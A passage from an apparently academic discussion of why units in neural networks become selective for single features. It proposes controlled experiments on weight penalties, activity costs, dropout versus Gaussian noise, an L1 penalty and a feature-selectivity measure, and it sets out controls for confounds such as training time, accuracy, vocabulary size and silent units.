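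Training might also leave a network at its current solution because every path to a better one passes through worse ones. Repeating the test with more noise or a higher learning rate would help check this. Another common check is to measure the loss along a straight line between the weights of two networks, but the results need careful interpretation. Brown and colleagues found that the loss along this line rose less as networks became wider, even though their units did not match any better. Wider networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers averaged their weights with random ones, so at least part of the smaller rise in loss came from greater tolerance of noise.

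The same method could test Whittington and colleagues' suggestion that learning may favour fewer units per factor because there are fewer weights to align. Merging four half-strength units into one lowers neither the activity cost nor the weight cost, so if noisy training repeatedly reduced four units to one but never split one into four, the learning process would be responsible.

### Changing one cost at a time

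Whittington and colleagues removed their constraints one at a time, and also trained variational autoencoders on images of three-dimensional shapes with six known factors. The networks separated the factors better when the weight penalties were stronger, and adding a ReLU to a standard model also helped. But the networks were not matched for loss, so some of the differences could reflect how well each network had learned the task.

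The proposed test would vary weight decay, squared activity cost, an L1 penalty, dropout and added noise separately, each at several strengths. It would compare networks when they first reached the same training loss, excluding the penalties, because selectivity changes as a network learns. It would also compare them after the same number of steps, because a heavily penalised network may need much longer to reach a given loss.

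Changing one cost at a time could miss an effect that requires several together. In the theory of Whittington and colleagues, an activity cost separates factors only when activations can't be negative and the size of the read-out weights is limited. Tests of the activity cost should therefore keep a small weight penalty and compare ReLU units with units whose activations can be negative. If the cost produced as many selective units when activations could be negative as it did with ReLU, that would be evidence against the activity view.

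Another useful experiment would compare dropout with Gaussian noise. If independent Gaussian noise of equal variance is added to every unit, a linear read-out has the same expected extra error however the code is rotated. With dropout, the extra error depends on the rotation, because dropout removes whole units. If only dropout adds selective units, the likely cause is that it treats units separately. If both add them to the same extent, the explanation must involve something else, such as the nonlinearity.

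The chance view makes a more specific prediction for the L1 penalty. In the autoencoder that Lecomte and colleagues studied, each feature usually ends up on the unit where its weight started largest. Before training, researchers could use the starting weights to predict each feature's unit, then train several networks from those same weights with the data in different orders. In a layer of 500 units, a random guess would be right only 0.2 per cent of the time. A high success rate would show that starting weights determine where features go, although the L1 penalty would still be the reason they concentrate on single units.

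### Penalising selectivity for features

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity for output classes, which leaves units free to be selective for features such as curves or wheels. Extending the experiment to features would take more than changing the labels, because the penalty can also remove information from a distributed code. If every unit has a class selectivity index of zero, every class has the same mean activation in every unit, and therefore along every direction, so those means no longer carry any information about class.

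The penalty should instead allow a unit to respond to a feature as long as it responds to others too. For unit u and feature j, let dᵤⱼ be the unit's mean activation with the feature minus its mean activation without it. The proposed measure is

cᵤ = maxⱼ dᵤⱼ² / Σⱼ dᵤⱼ².

The measure c is 1 if only one feature affects the unit's mean activation, and 1/k if k features affect it equally. Adding a constant to the activations or rescaling them doesn't change c. Suppose four units represent four features. If each unit responds to one feature, c is 1 for every unit. If each unit instead responds equally strongly to all four, with a suitable pattern of signs, c is 1/4 and the feature directions are still perpendicular. The network can therefore satisfy the penalty without losing any features.

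The first experiments would need artificial data with known, independent features, because correlations between features would also change dᵤⱼ. Leavitt and Morcos calculated their index on each small batch of training images. A rare feature might be missing from such a batch, so every batch should contain enough examples with and without each feature.

Researchers would measure how much penalising selectivity raises the training loss, excluding the penalty itself. As a control, they would apply the same penalty to a fixed set of random directions, leaving the units free to be selective. Any added penalty might make training harder, so only a larger rise in loss than in the control would show that selectivity in single units is valuable. They should also record the change in activity, because on the activity view a network with mixed units could do the task equally well but use more energy.

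### Confounds and controls

Harder tasks usually take longer to learn, and a network's units may become more selective simply because it trains for longer. In Martin's networks with larger starting weights and a vocabulary of 30 words, lists of seven took about three times as long to learn as single words. Some networks that learn single words should therefore train for as long as those that learn lists. Others could receive noisy letters that make single words as hard to learn as lists. If the networks given noisy letters develop as many selective units as those that learn lists, difficulty is a better explanation than interference.

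Differences in accuracy can bias a comparison between networks even when their training times match. Researchers can avoid the bias from leaving out errors by comparing networks only on words they all get right, or by scoring every word in every network and reporting accuracy separately.

Comparing vocabularies of different sizes causes a similar problem. To compare a 300-word vocabulary with a 30-word one, researchers should repeatedly draw 30 words from the larger set, calculate B-sel on each sample and average the counts. For letter units, each sample should contain each letter three times, as the smaller vocabulary does.

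Silent units can distort both the scores and the totals. If 20 of the 200 units in a layer are selective, their share is 10 per cent. If 80 of the others stop responding, the share among working units rises to 17 per cent, although no unit has become more selective. Studies should report the number of selective units, the number of working units and how many items a unit must respond to before it counts as working.

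Finally, researchers should choose the main cut-off for calling a unit highly selective before training, and show the full distribution of selectivity scores. A small general increase in selectivity can push many units over a low cut-off without producing anything like a grandmother cell. It would be better evidence that training had produced a distinct group of dedicated units if the distribution had separate peaks for ordinary and highly selective units after training but not before.
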